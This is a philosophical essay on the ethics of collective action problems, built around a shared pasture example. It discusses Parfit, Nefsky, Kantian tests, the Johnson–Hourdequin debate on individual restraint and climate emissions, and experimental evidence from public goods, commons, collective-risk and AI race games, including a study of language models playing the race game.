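Someone might also complain that a herder who adds a cow takes more than her share of the grass. This complaint can apply even if no one else has sacrificed anything, but it depends on what her share is. Giving every household the same number of cows may seem fair to one household and unfair to another with more children to feed. Herders need an agreement partly to settle such questions.

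The Kantian test looks more promising where nobody is cooperating, because it concerns what everyone *could* do. Kant held that we should act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that we could will everyone to follow. Parfit observes that in a prisoner's dilemma nobody could rationally will that everyone take the selfish option, so a group of Kantians would all cooperate. A herder fails the test if her policy is to add a cow whenever doing so benefits her, because all ten herders would lose if everyone followed that policy.

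The result depends heavily on how she describes her policy. A crude version of the test would forbid anyone to practise medicine, since nobody could will that everyone be a doctor. The natural fix is a narrower maxim, such as practising medicine where doctors are needed. But then the herder may narrow her maxim too. Parfit notes that he could rationally will that no one contribute when he knows that his contribution would make no difference.

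Suppose the seventh herder's policy is to add a cow only when the pasture can no longer be saved. If all ten herders had followed it, nobody would have added the first cow and the grass would still be growing, so the policy passes easily. But if she would have added the cow even when the pasture could still be saved, that isn't her real policy, and the one she is acting on fails.

The case is harder when a herder adds a cow because she *expects* the others to ruin the grass. If all ten herders follow her policy, none of them adds a cow when they trust one another, but all of them do when they don't, and their suspicions prove correct. The test therefore cannot settle whether her policy is acceptable unless we know what the herders have reason to expect of one another. An effective agreement would have given them a basis for those expectations.

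### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a voter who thinks she is helping Clinton to win but doesn't believe her vote will decide the election. Nefsky thinks this voter has grasped something important. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can make real progress towards an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

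Being part of the cause is not enough. Nefsky describes a driver who adds a coin to a parking meter that is already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer later sees that the meter shows a time past six and does not write a ticket. The coin is part of the reason the officer doesn't write one, but it was superfluous, because there was no chance that the driver would get a ticket for underpaying.

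On this account, an act helps to bring about an outcome only if it could be part of the cause. When the person acts, it must also be possible that the outcome will fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act that way, and possible that it will happen, at least partly because enough do. Suppose 10,000 people can each add a pint of water to a cart, and the water will be shared equally among 10,000 thirsty people in the desert. Each pint gives every thirsty person one extra drop, which nobody can feel. As long as it is uncertain whether enough people will add their pints, each has a reason to add hers. The account does not require any one pint to cross a threshold, so it can apply to pain even if pain has no sharp boundaries.

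In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo replaces the other contributors with machines. Suppose a single machine will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. One more pint is useless in either case, but it still seems possible that the thirsty will go without relief because too little water reached the cart. Nefsky could reply that a machine does not act, so the failure would not be due to a lack of *acts*. Fanciullo argues that she must then say the same of 9,999 separate machines, each as likely to release a pint as the person it replaces. He finds it implausible that a person has a good reason to add her pint when the other contributors are people but no reason when they are equally reliable machines.

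It is less implausible if part of the reason is that she would be joining others in something worthwhile. But that is Cullity's explanation, and it weakens Nefsky's claim that the reason comes from what the pint does.

Another worry is how strong the reason to help is. Nefsky objects that an act's expected effect may be so small that a minor convenience outweighs it, and Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the appeal to helping fails by the same standard. The two conditions specify when there is a reason to help, but not why a ten-thousandth part in relieving someone's thirst should outweigh one's own wish for a drink.

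### The six accounts on one pasture

A herder's cow may make no difference to the fate of a pasture for different reasons. All ten herders may add a cow on the same morning, so that none of them could have saved the pasture alone. She may be the seventh herder to arrive, after the sixth cow has already destroyed the grass. Or a drought may kill the grass that summer however few cows there are. The accounts differ on whether adding her cow is wrong in these cases.

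| Account | All ten add a cow at once | She comes seventh | A drought kills the grass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts judged as a set** | Wrong | Wrong if she would have added the cow in any case | Not wrong |
| **Participation** | Not wrong without a shared aim | Not wrong without a shared aim | Not wrong without a shared aim |
| **Fairness** | Not wrong, as nobody is holding back | Not wrong, as restraint now achieves nothing | Not wrong |
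| **Universalisation** | Depends on her policy | Not wrong if the ruin is her reason | Not wrong if the drought is her reason |
| **Helping** | A reason to hold back if enough others still might | No reason to hold back | No reason to hold back |
| **Responsibility without causation** | As much to blame as the others | Probably not to blame for the ruin | Not to blame for the ruin |

The verdict on the seventh herder's cow, judged as one of a set, is based on two of Parfit's cases. In the first, X tricks a man into drinking a deadly poison, and Y kills him painlessly before it works. Parfit thinks both act wrongly, because the man would have lived only if both had acted differently. In the second, Y knows about the poison and causes the man's death only as a side effect of saving someone else. Here X alone is to blame, because Y would not have harmed the man if X had not poisoned him.

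The seventh herder could be like either version of Y. If she meant to add her cow whatever happened, she is one of the herders who ruined the grass, because if one neighbour had held back, her cow would have been the sixth and the grass would still have been lost. If she adds her cow only because the grass has already gone, one neighbour's restraint would have saved it, and she played no part in ruining it.

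Persson and Savulescu's voting machine example does not settle her case, because everyone in it votes before the machine starts counting. Someone who votes for execution after Vic is dead may be just as callous as the other voters, but it would be strange to hold him responsible for the death.

Several of the accounts apply only where people could have done better by acting differently together, and the drought case fails that condition. The herder's cow does as little harm there as when she comes seventh, but no restraint by the herders, alone or together, could have kept the grass alive. On Parfit's account, people harm others together only if they could have avoided the harm by acting differently. Cullity requires a joint effort that is under way and worth joining, and Nefsky requires a better outcome that enough people might still bring about. The Kantian test compares a policy that everyone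 could follow with a better one. Kutz's account is the exception, because a bomber is accountable for the plan he joined, not for an alternative that the crews neglected.

When all ten herders add a cow on the same morning, they could have stopped at five, but they have no reason to expect one another to stop. An agreement would give them one. Adding a cow could then be unfair, because a herder who did so could exploit the sacrifice of those who kept to the limit. If it was uncertain whether enough of them would keep to it, her restraint might also help. And she could no longer defend adding her cow by saying that she expected the others to ruin the grass.

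Without an agreement, the case against the seventh herder's cow is much weaker, but she may still be at fault for the fact that there is no agreement. Parfit says that when people could do better by coordinating, someone who has done the best he can, given what the others do, has not necessarily done what he ought. He should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better together, and if he could have persuaded the group to do so, he ought to have. On this view, if the seventh herder could have persuaded her neighbours to stop at five cows, she ought to have done so before the sixth went out, even if adding a seventh now does no harm.

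## Must anyone hold back alone while others carry on?

Johnson argued in 2003 that a herder who is still trying to persuade her neighbours to limit their cows need not limit her own in the meantime. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin disagreed, and by the end of their exchange, which ran to four papers in the journal *Environmental Values*, Johnson had given up part of his claim.

### The futility argument

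Johnson rejects the common view that the herder should cut her use to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same.

1. No single user takes enough to damage the commons. Only the total does harm.
2. One person's use is therefore not wrong in itself, and the only reason to hold back alone is to help save the commons.
3. Saving the commons takes restraint by nearly all its users.
4. A user who holds back alone bears the whole cost, shares the benefit with everyone and may simply leave more for less scrupulous users. The others can all see that they would face the same losses, so she cannot reasonably expect enough of them to follow her.
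5. Her sacrifice therefore has no reasonable chance of achieving its purpose.
6. People have a duty to make sacrifices for the common good, but not pointless ones, so she has no duty to hold back alone.
7. Working for an agreement does have a point. She can warn the other users, appeal to their interests and propose rules, and nobody can take the results of her efforts as he could take the grass she spared.
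8. Her duty to promote the common good therefore requires her to work for an agreement, and to keep to it once it is in place.

Organising may look like another commons, since every herder would rather leave it to somebody else. Johnson admits the temptation but thinks organising has two advantages over holding back alone. A neighbour can undo one herder's restraint by the end of the summer by adding a cow, but neighbours who don't help organise do not undo an organiser's work in persuading others. An organiser can also explain what she wants, while a herder who only keeps a cow at home has to hope that the others notice and understand.

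The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that one user's restraint does no good by itself and that it will not lead others to hold back. The first assumption is doubtful even on the pasture. Where damage is gradual, a herder who keeps her cow at home spares her neighbours a loss of 1.8 even if nobody follows her. Her restraint is futile only if somebody else puts out another cow to eat the grass hers would have eaten.

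The argument that cutting back alone is futile works better for a fishery, where other boats can catch whatever one boat leaves, than for carbon dioxide. Johnson does not expect other people to emit more because one person emits less. Cutting emissions alone is therefore futile only if one person's emissions are harmless, and the estimates of expected harm give good reason to doubt that they are.

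The size of the sacrifice matters too. Johnson compares holding back alone to a bet, which becomes more reasonable as the chance of winning rises or the stake falls. A smaller sacrifice lowers the stake and also raises the chance of winning, because other people are more likely to make it without being asked. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to a herder who feeds her family from her cows than to someone who wants to take a Sunday drive.

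### Pebbles on a pile

Johnson tests the argument against cases of killing. A murderer cannot excuse himself by saying others will go on murdering, because each murder has its own victim. A poisoner who gives his victim many doses, each harmless alone, cannot excuse himself either, because he controls the total and can save the victim by stopping.

The third killing is closer to a commons. Many people each throw a pebble onto a growing pile on top of an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, but together they will crush him, and nobody can save him by refusing alone. The futility argument seems to imply that each person may throw a pebble.

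Johnson replies that the throwers usually have little to lose by refusing. He would partly excuse them if a dictator threatened to imprison or kill anyone who refused. The more important difference, he thinks, is that people already agree that one should not contribute to the death of an innocent person, and widely accepted moral beliefs work as collective agreements. No such consensus exists about a commons that everyone could use harmlessly until recently.

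This reply fits badly with the rest of his argument. A shared belief that throwing is wrong does not help the man if everyone throws anyway. One person's refusal is then as pointless as one herder's restraint, yet Johnson still thinks that the thrower does wrong, even if fear reduces the blame. If he is right, people can have a duty to refuse even when refusing has no chance of success. The reply also makes the duty depend on how many people already believe in it, so in a society that approved of stoning, the throwers would seem to do nothing wrong.

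### Integrity

Hourdequin replied to Johnson in "Climate, Collective Action and Individual Ethical Obligations" (2010). Johnson accepts that people ought to work for a collective solution to climate change, and Hourdequin argues that someone with this commitment should also cut her own emissions. She takes integrity to involve making certain commitments central to who one is and keeping them consistent with each other. She finds it "odd and morally problematic" for a climate activist to be careless about her own emissions.

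Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, argues that because people have a duty to work for a political solution and ought to live with integrity, they also have a duty to reduce their own emissions, unless they are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect of them. Other commitments can outweigh this duty. Al Gore may fly around the country to campaign about the climate, because those emissions could lead to much larger cuts, and a parent need not impose harsh changes on her children. Hedberg doesn't specify exactly how much integrity requires, but suggests that people should try to do a little more than they do now. He thinks integrity clearly rules out emissions that serve nothing a person cares much about.

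Hedberg compares the careless activist to a politician who campaigns against hunger but never gives to charity, a plantation owner who calls for abolition while keeping slaves, and an animal-rights campaigner who eats factory-farmed meat. All three seem to lack integrity, but the comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the plantation owner wrongs the people he enslaves whatever he says in public, and a gift to charity would feed somebody. Johnson could condemn the slaveholding and still deny that a herder must make a sacrifice that helps nobody.

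What the herder asks for also matters. If she urges her neighbours to keep their cows at home voluntarily while she adds one, she is a hypocrite. But if she proposes a quota that would bind everybody, she can say she will keep to it as soon as the others do. Many people vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money in the meantime, and most of us don't think they are insincere.

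Hourdequin also values integrity because it shows other people how seriously one takes a commitment. If a politician praises environmental laws but lives lavishly, people may doubt that he means it. This seems right, but it supports restraint because of its effect on other people, so it does not show that the herder owes restraint when nobody is persuaded by it.

Hedberg accepts a version of this limit. Someone who doesn't believe in God can fail to pray for the climate without lacking integrity, because she doesn't think praying would help. He concludes that if personal cuts did nothing to encourage political action, it would be hard to explain why integrity required them. But he also borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Hill, in which an old woman in Nazi Germany protests against a new law persecuting Jews. Her neighbours think she is a silly eccentric, she has no hope of stopping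 anything, and she will be harassed for protesting. Hedberg thinks she deserves praise, and that integrity may explain why.

The two cases are compatible if the woman's protest expresses what she believes, while a prayer would express something the atheist does not believe. Keeping a cow at home could be like the protest, since a herder may do it to refuse to take part in ruining the grass. But we can admire the woman without thinking that she would have done wrong by staying silent. Johnson had already accepted in 2003 that holding back alone may be praiseworthy, as long as it does not replace organising or cause severe hardship to oneself or one's dependants.

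Integrity can also require people who hold back to speak up. A herder who keeps her cow at home but never mentions the pasture to anyone has met only half of her commitment. Hedberg thinks this version of the argument would persuade more Americans, because many already believe in greener habits but few take political action. In one survey, 76 per cent said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving, though only 15 per cent of them did so often or always. Only about 10 per cent of Americans had contacted a politician about climate change in the past year.

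### What if no agreement is coming?

Maltais (2013), in *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, thinks that both sides neglect the likelihood of an agreement, and argues that fairness can require restraint before one exists. On the estimates he uses, humanity could emit about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total and have an even chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees, and it had already emitted half of that. A tonne emitted before governments agree on a limit uses up as much of the remaining budget as a tonne emitted afterwards, so someone who emits freely until then leaves less for everybody else.

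Likewise, if the herders will probably adopt a quota next spring, a herder who puts out extra cows all autumn is using up grass that they will soon share. But this reasoning holds only if there is a reasonable chance that the limit will come. Maltais thought governments were unlikely to impose one in time, and concluded that neither fairness nor integrity required people to make burdensome cuts. He thought they should still make cuts that were little or no burden, and vote for the parties that would do most to bring about a limit.

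Maltais's conclusion has an awkward implication: the less willing people are to cooperate, the less each of them has to do, so a society could escape the duty if its members were unwilling enough. Maltais accepts that this is disheartening and says he wants to draw attention to how bad the political conditions are. What people do now affects whether a limit becomes likely, so his conclusion does not entitle us to treat those conditions as fixed.

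### Persons formed by their relations

In her other reply to Johnson, Hourdequin questions how theorists set up the problem. In a payoff table, each herder has interests that she could list without mentioning her neighbours. Hourdequin draws instead on a Confucian view that people are formed by their relationships, and argues that it reduces the contrast between what is rational for one person and for the group.

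Hourdequin and Wong (2005), in *A Relational Approach to Environmental Ethics*, found in classical Chinese philosophy a conception of the self in which other people are part of one's identity. Hassoun and Wong (2016), in *Conserving Nature; Preserving Identity*, explain the idea through the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. In the *Analects*, a person is always a parent or child, a student or teacher, and never simply a moral agent. Confucius appears submissive and almost inarticulate in his local community but fluent at court, so describing his character involves describing the people he is with.

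Suppose that a loss of 1 to a neighbour matters to the herder as much as a loss of *w* to herself. Adding a cow is then worth 0.8 − 1.8*w* to her, which is negative once *w* is larger than 4/9. So if her neighbours' losses matter to her even half as much as her own, she does better by holding back whatever they do. This simplifies the Confucian view, which concerns who she is and not only how generous she feels, but it shows that the conflict between her good and the group's depends on an assumption about what she cares about.

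On this view, she does not have to ruin herself for the village. Hassoun and Wong argue that a person who always denies her own interests cannot keep her relationships healthy. They retell the story of the sage-king Shun, a famously devoted son who married without asking his parents because he knew that they would refuse. Obeying them would have deprived him of one of life's most important relationships and made him bitter towards them. But the responsibilities Hassoun and Wong describe are to particular people, such as a parent or a ruler, so they fit a village pasture better than the atmosphere, where most of the people harmed are strangers or not yet born.

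### How far Johnson gave way

Johnson conceded part of the point in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011). He now agreed that people are obliged to reduce their emissions, but not to the level that would be sustainable if everyone else did the same. In his view, they owe limited reductions "in the service of" their primary obligation, which is to organise and support schemes that ensure that everyone cuts emissions and that the environment benefits in proportion to the sacrifices.

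Hedberg calls this a retraction, but Johnson had only partly changed his view. In 2003 he had already given three reasons for holding back alone. It might encourage people to persevere with political work. It could be a form of "pioneering", as when people who live without cars discover where a town most needs buses. And it might help an organiser convince others of her sincerity, since many people think it hypocritical to demand changes that one hasn't made oneself. By 2011 he treated limited restraint in support of an agreement as an obligation, not merely something an organiser had reason to do.

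Suppose that the pasture can carry no extra cows and that a herder has already added four. The common view that Johnson rejected would require her to remove all four. On his later view, she might need to remove only one or two, if that were enough for the neighbours to take her proposal seriously. They would also have to be able to see what she was doing. Keeping a cow at home in secret would not meet this obligation, because it would do nothing for the agreement, but Hourdequin's appeal to integrity would still apply to her.

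Johnson offered to agree with Hourdequin if she recognised a fundamental difference between our obligations in a tragedy of the commons and our obligations to avoid acts that are harmful in themselves.

### Can restraint change the problem?

Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, answers that Johnson underestimates what one person's restraint can do. She argues that restraint communicates something to other people and can change the structure of a collective action problem, making it easier to solve. In her view, such problems are much harder among people who behave as traditional game theory assumes than among people who are inclined to cooperate and trust others to do the same.

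Among the ten herders, a herder who holds back loses 0.8, but each neighbour who follows her example spares her a loss of 0.2, so four followers would make up for it. In the assurance problem, a herder does best to hold back only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the others will too. If another herder's example raised her confidence from 70 to 85 per cent, holding back would become her best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same example would leave her with as much reason to add a cow as before.

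Hourdequin could reply that their motives are not fixed either. If enough people hold back, adding a cow may start to look shameful, and the prisoner's dilemma may become an assurance problem. Experimenters have studied whether one party's example has this effect by watching how people respond to early contributors.

She concludes from this that we need moral norms that promote restraint in using a commons, and that we ought to follow them ourselves. But the need for a norm does not immediately imply that one person should follow it when hardly anyone else does. Maltais discusses an argument by the philosopher Dale Jamieson that helps to fill this gap. Jamieson thinks green virtues would never take hold if people judged every green act by its results. Likewise, if each herder waited for proof that her own restraint would work, no norm could get started. Jamieson makes an exception for cases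 in which too few people will cooperate whatever one does, and Maltais thinks climate change is such a case.

### Where they still disagree

By 2011 Hourdequin and Johnson both held that people should work for a collective solution and owe some restraint in the meantime. Hourdequin described their remaining disagreement as one over how far personal cuts spur broader change, which is a factual question. They also differed on a moral question, because she had argued that integrity calls for restraint, whereas Johnson bases it on how it helps an agreement. These questions are separate, and a herder's duties depend on the answers to both.

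| | **Her example influences others** | **Her example influences nobody** |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity requires restraint whatever its effects** | She should hold back, even in secret, and work for an agreement | She should still hold back, and work for an agreement |
| **Restraint matters only as a means to agreement** | She should hold back as far as that helps to bring an agreement about | She may add her cow, but should work for an agreement |

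If Johnson is right that examples have little influence and that restraint matters only as a means, a herder who spends her evenings organising and still adds a cow has done nothing wrong. Keeping the cow at home might even be wrong if it led her to feel that she had done her part and to stop organising. If Hourdequin is right that examples do influence others, Johnson's own principle would require more restraint than he seems to have expected, even without her appeal to integrity. That appeal makes a practical difference mainly where an example influences nobody, and Hedberg's comparison with prayer suggests that it is weakest there.

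Johnson applies his argument to companies too. In 2003 he wrote that we cannot expect them to adopt costly environmental plans voluntarily, because this puts them at a disadvantage against competitors who do not. He made an exception for measures that pay, for instance because customers like them or because the company expects the law to require them soon. But he thought a company deserves condemnation if it actively opposes an agreement to bind all its competitors. On Hourdequin's view, a company that publicly asks for limits should already accept some of them itself. Johnson's later position would also require this, but only if the company's restraint made its competitors or the government more likely to agree.

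## Do people cooperate without an enforced agreement, and does one party's example help?

Johnson and Hourdequin disagreed about how much one herder's restraint would encourage her neighbours to hold back too. Experimenters have studied this by paying small groups to play games with payoffs like those of a commons.

### How many people match what others give

In a public goods game, each player divides some money between herself and a fund that benefits everyone. Giving to the fund is like keeping a cow at home. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports such a game, played in groups of four by 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. Each player began with 20 tokens. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the giver, so giving a token cost the giver 0.6 and brought the other three 1.2 in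 total. Each player would end with 20 tokens if everybody kept everything and 32 if everybody gave everything. The players were therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, like the ten herders.

The players first decided how much to give without knowing anyone else's choice. Then each filled in a table stating how much she would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. In each group, one member chosen by a die roll gave the amount set by her table, while the other three gave what they had first decided. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a player real money. The groups played only once, so nobody could gain from a reputation for generosity.

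Half of the players, 22 of the 44 Zurich students, were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators did not behave as theory predicts for people who give out of altruism or because giving feels good. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that such people are predicted to give the same amount whatever others do.

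Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others. Only four of the 22 matched the average exactly, and fewer than 12 per cent of the entries in the group's tables were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues think this may explain why contributions fall in almost all public goods games that last several rounds. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens, and then half of the players give 90 per cent of the previous round's average while the other half give nothing, the average falls to 4.5 in the next round, then to about 2, then to 0.9.

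In later experiments that varied the payoffs, most strong conditional cooperators kept matching others only when doing so made the group better off. *Social Comparison and Pro-Social Behavior*, a field experiment on charitable giving, also supports the idea that people give more when others do.

These results support Johnson's argument more than they first appear to. If one player in a group of four switches from giving nothing to giving all 20 tokens, each of the others sees the average contribution of their fellow players rise by 6.7 tokens. In a group of ten it rises by 2.2, and in a city of a million the change would be too small to notice. So in a large commons, even a population of only conditional cooperators would hardly react to one person's restraint unless something made her example stand out.

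### Going first

A player can stand out by contributing before the others decide. Suppose that one of the four Zurich players gives all 20 tokens first, and that the other three would otherwise give nothing. Her contribution alone leaves her 12 tokens worse off. She gets back 0.4 tokens for each token the others add, so she breaks even if they give 30 in total, an average of 10 each. She might come close with the mix of people in the Zurich experiment, since about half would nearly match her and many of the rest would give nothing. Fischbacher and colleagues mention in a footnote that even a selfish player may gain by giving if she expects a conditional cooperator to decide after her.

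Werner Güth and colleagues tested leadership by example in a 2007 experiment. In some groups, a leader contributed before the other members. These groups gave more than groups in which everyone decided at once, especially when the leader could also exclude members.

This is evidence that an example can influence others, at least in a small group that can see it. But everyone in the group receives the same amount from the fund, so a leader who gives more than her followers always earns less than they do. If they give much less, she may also end up with less than if she had kept her tokens. If her followers respond to each other's smaller gifts in later rounds, her example may delay the decline in contributions without stopping it.

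### Talk and fines

Experiments with shared resources support Johnson's view that explaining what one wants works better than silently holding back. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), named after Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words, studied groups under different rules. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could penalise one another but not talk, and some talked once and could then penalise one another. No outside authority enforced the players' agreements.

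Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, summarizes the laboratory experiments. Anonymous players who cannot communicate take too much from a shared resource. When they can talk, they take less and earn more together, even though nothing binds them to what they say. This result contradicts game theory's prediction that such talk will make no difference.

Penalties have been less effective when players cannot talk. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which players could fine each other, make non-binding agreements, or do both. Fines did not increase cooperation, with or without an agreement, but agreements were significantly more effective. In other commons experiments, the benefit of talking lasted even after players could no longer communicate.

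The experiments suggest that agreements can succeed, at least in small groups, without the monitoring and sanctions that Johnson considered necessary. But they also strengthen his main conclusion, because a herder who persuades her neighbours to talk about the pasture will probably achieve more than one who keeps her cow at home and says nothing.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which players had to invest enough together to avoid a shared loss. Communication improved the results, mainly because cooperative players kept investing when their group had fallen behind. It did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, so a group with many of them would need some way to make them contribute or to avoid the loss without their help.

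### Known and unknown thresholds

That game derives from one that Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues designed to represent climate change, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players each received €40. Over ten rounds, each could put €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common account, and the group had to collect €120. If it succeeded, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the experimenters spent the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it failed, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

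If every player contributed a fair share of €20, each kept €20. If nobody contributed, each player would keep €36 on average at a risk of 10 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. So the players had a clear financial reason to want the group to succeed only when the risk was 90 per cent. At that risk, they faced an assurance problem. A player whose five partners had already contributed €100 did far better by adding the last €20 than by keeping her €40 with a 90 per cent chance of losing it. But if her partners had contributed nothing, even her whole €40 would have been wasted.

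Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at the highest risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Higher risk did raise contributions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups fell short by a small margin, which is the worst result because the players had contributed most of what was needed and still faced the loss. Selfishness alone does not explain the failures at 90 per cent risk. Many players probably doubted that the others would do their part, or hoped that somebody else would make up the difference.

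Milinski's players knew the threshold, the total they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know it. Groups could coordinate to avoid catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes the same pattern across several experiments. Groups with an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups with no threshold, but usually not enough to reach it.

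*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that uncertainty can turn a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the pasture example, even slight uncertainty is enough. A herder who knows that the sixth extra cow would ruin the grass has a selfish reason not to add it. But if the pasture is equally likely to fail at the sixth, seventh or eighth cow, there is only a one-in-three chance that she would lose 2 by adding the sixth. Her expected loss is 0.67, which is less than the 1 she gains, so she does better by adding it.

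In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed while uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail once it passed a dividing line. The players' behaviour changed sharply around that line, as predicted. Players who knew the threshold gave roughly what they had pledged, while players who did not know it pledged less than they had proposed and gave even less.

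A herder who wants her neighbours to hold back might therefore do more good by finding out how many cows the pasture can support than by keeping one of her own off it. Her example matters most when the others can see that it would take only a few more people holding back to save the pasture.

### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a different game, in which restraint means falling behind a rival. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology, and in every round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development.

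- Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
- Unsafe also paid more in each round. It earned 2.4 units against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6.
- A race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds.
- The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the two were level, they shared it.
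- The winner could suffer a setback and lose all her earnings from the race. The chance was the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the two shared the prize, both faced this risk, but an outright loser faced none.

The maximum risk determines whether two cautious players do better than two reckless ones. These are one player's expected earnings when each side makes the same choice throughout:

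| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | She is always Unsafe, her rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so racing does them no harm. At higher maximum risks, both would gain from mutual restraint, but each is still tempted to cheat a little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent.

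After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56 per cent of the time at both the middle and the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants were not. Participants' attitudes to risk, which a separate gambling task measured beforehand, did not predict how they played either.

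A rival's previous move was a better predictor of what a participant would choose. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. This fits conditional cooperation, and it would mean that caution and recklessness both spread. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating it as cause and effect. The two players shared a history, so something earlier in the race may have influenced both.

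The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in the analysis that controlled for each participant's opening move (p = 0.048). Without that control, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

The game also lacks the shared harm that is central to a commons. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so nobody chose Safe to protect the others. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether competitors copy one another, but little about whether they would hold back for everyone's sake.

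### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time and its GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 per cent of the time and its Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

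The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. The other player's last move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 43 per cent, though probably not because it imitated the other player. It chose Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Since both players followed this policy, the other player's last move mostly reflected the level of risk.

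Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent, so adding competitors had no consistent effect. Changing the prompt to describe a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious had a much larger effect, raising Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

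Language models may not understand the game well. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Pham and colleagues regard their results as exploratory. The results suggest caution in using language models to predict how rival companies would respond to restraint, because the prediction would depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

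### Small stakes and student players

The Zurich students earned about $21 on average, and participants in the human AI race could earn at most £7. Someone who gives up a few pounds to be fair might not give up her livelihood, so the experiments may make restraint look easier than it is for a herder who lives off her cows.

Other features of the laboratory probably make cooperation harder. The players were usually strangers who would never meet again, while herders in one village know each other and can shame a neighbour who adds a cow. In her field studies, Ostrom found shared pastures that had lasted for centuries, far longer than contributions usually last in a public goods game. We can't infer much from either the experiments or the field studies about a commons with millions of anonymous users.

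Most of these experiments also had people decide for themselves, whereas governments and companies act through representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) describes a collective-risk game in which groups elected someone to decide for them and could later vote that person out. The groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up the shortfall. If ministers and managers behave the same way, they may treat a rival's restraint as a chance to do less, and experiments with individual students will overstate how far restraint spreads.

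## Why would anyone owe it to others to seek an agreement?

Johnson and Hourdequin disagreed about restraint, but both thought that the herders should work for an agreement. The experiments give a herder a practical reason to call a meeting, since groups that talk usually take less and earn more, but they don't show whether she would wrong anybody by staying at home. Philosophers have based a duty to seek agreement on the common good, not harming others, justice, the need for a common authority, and mutual advantage. The choice of basis affects how strict the duty is and whom it binds.

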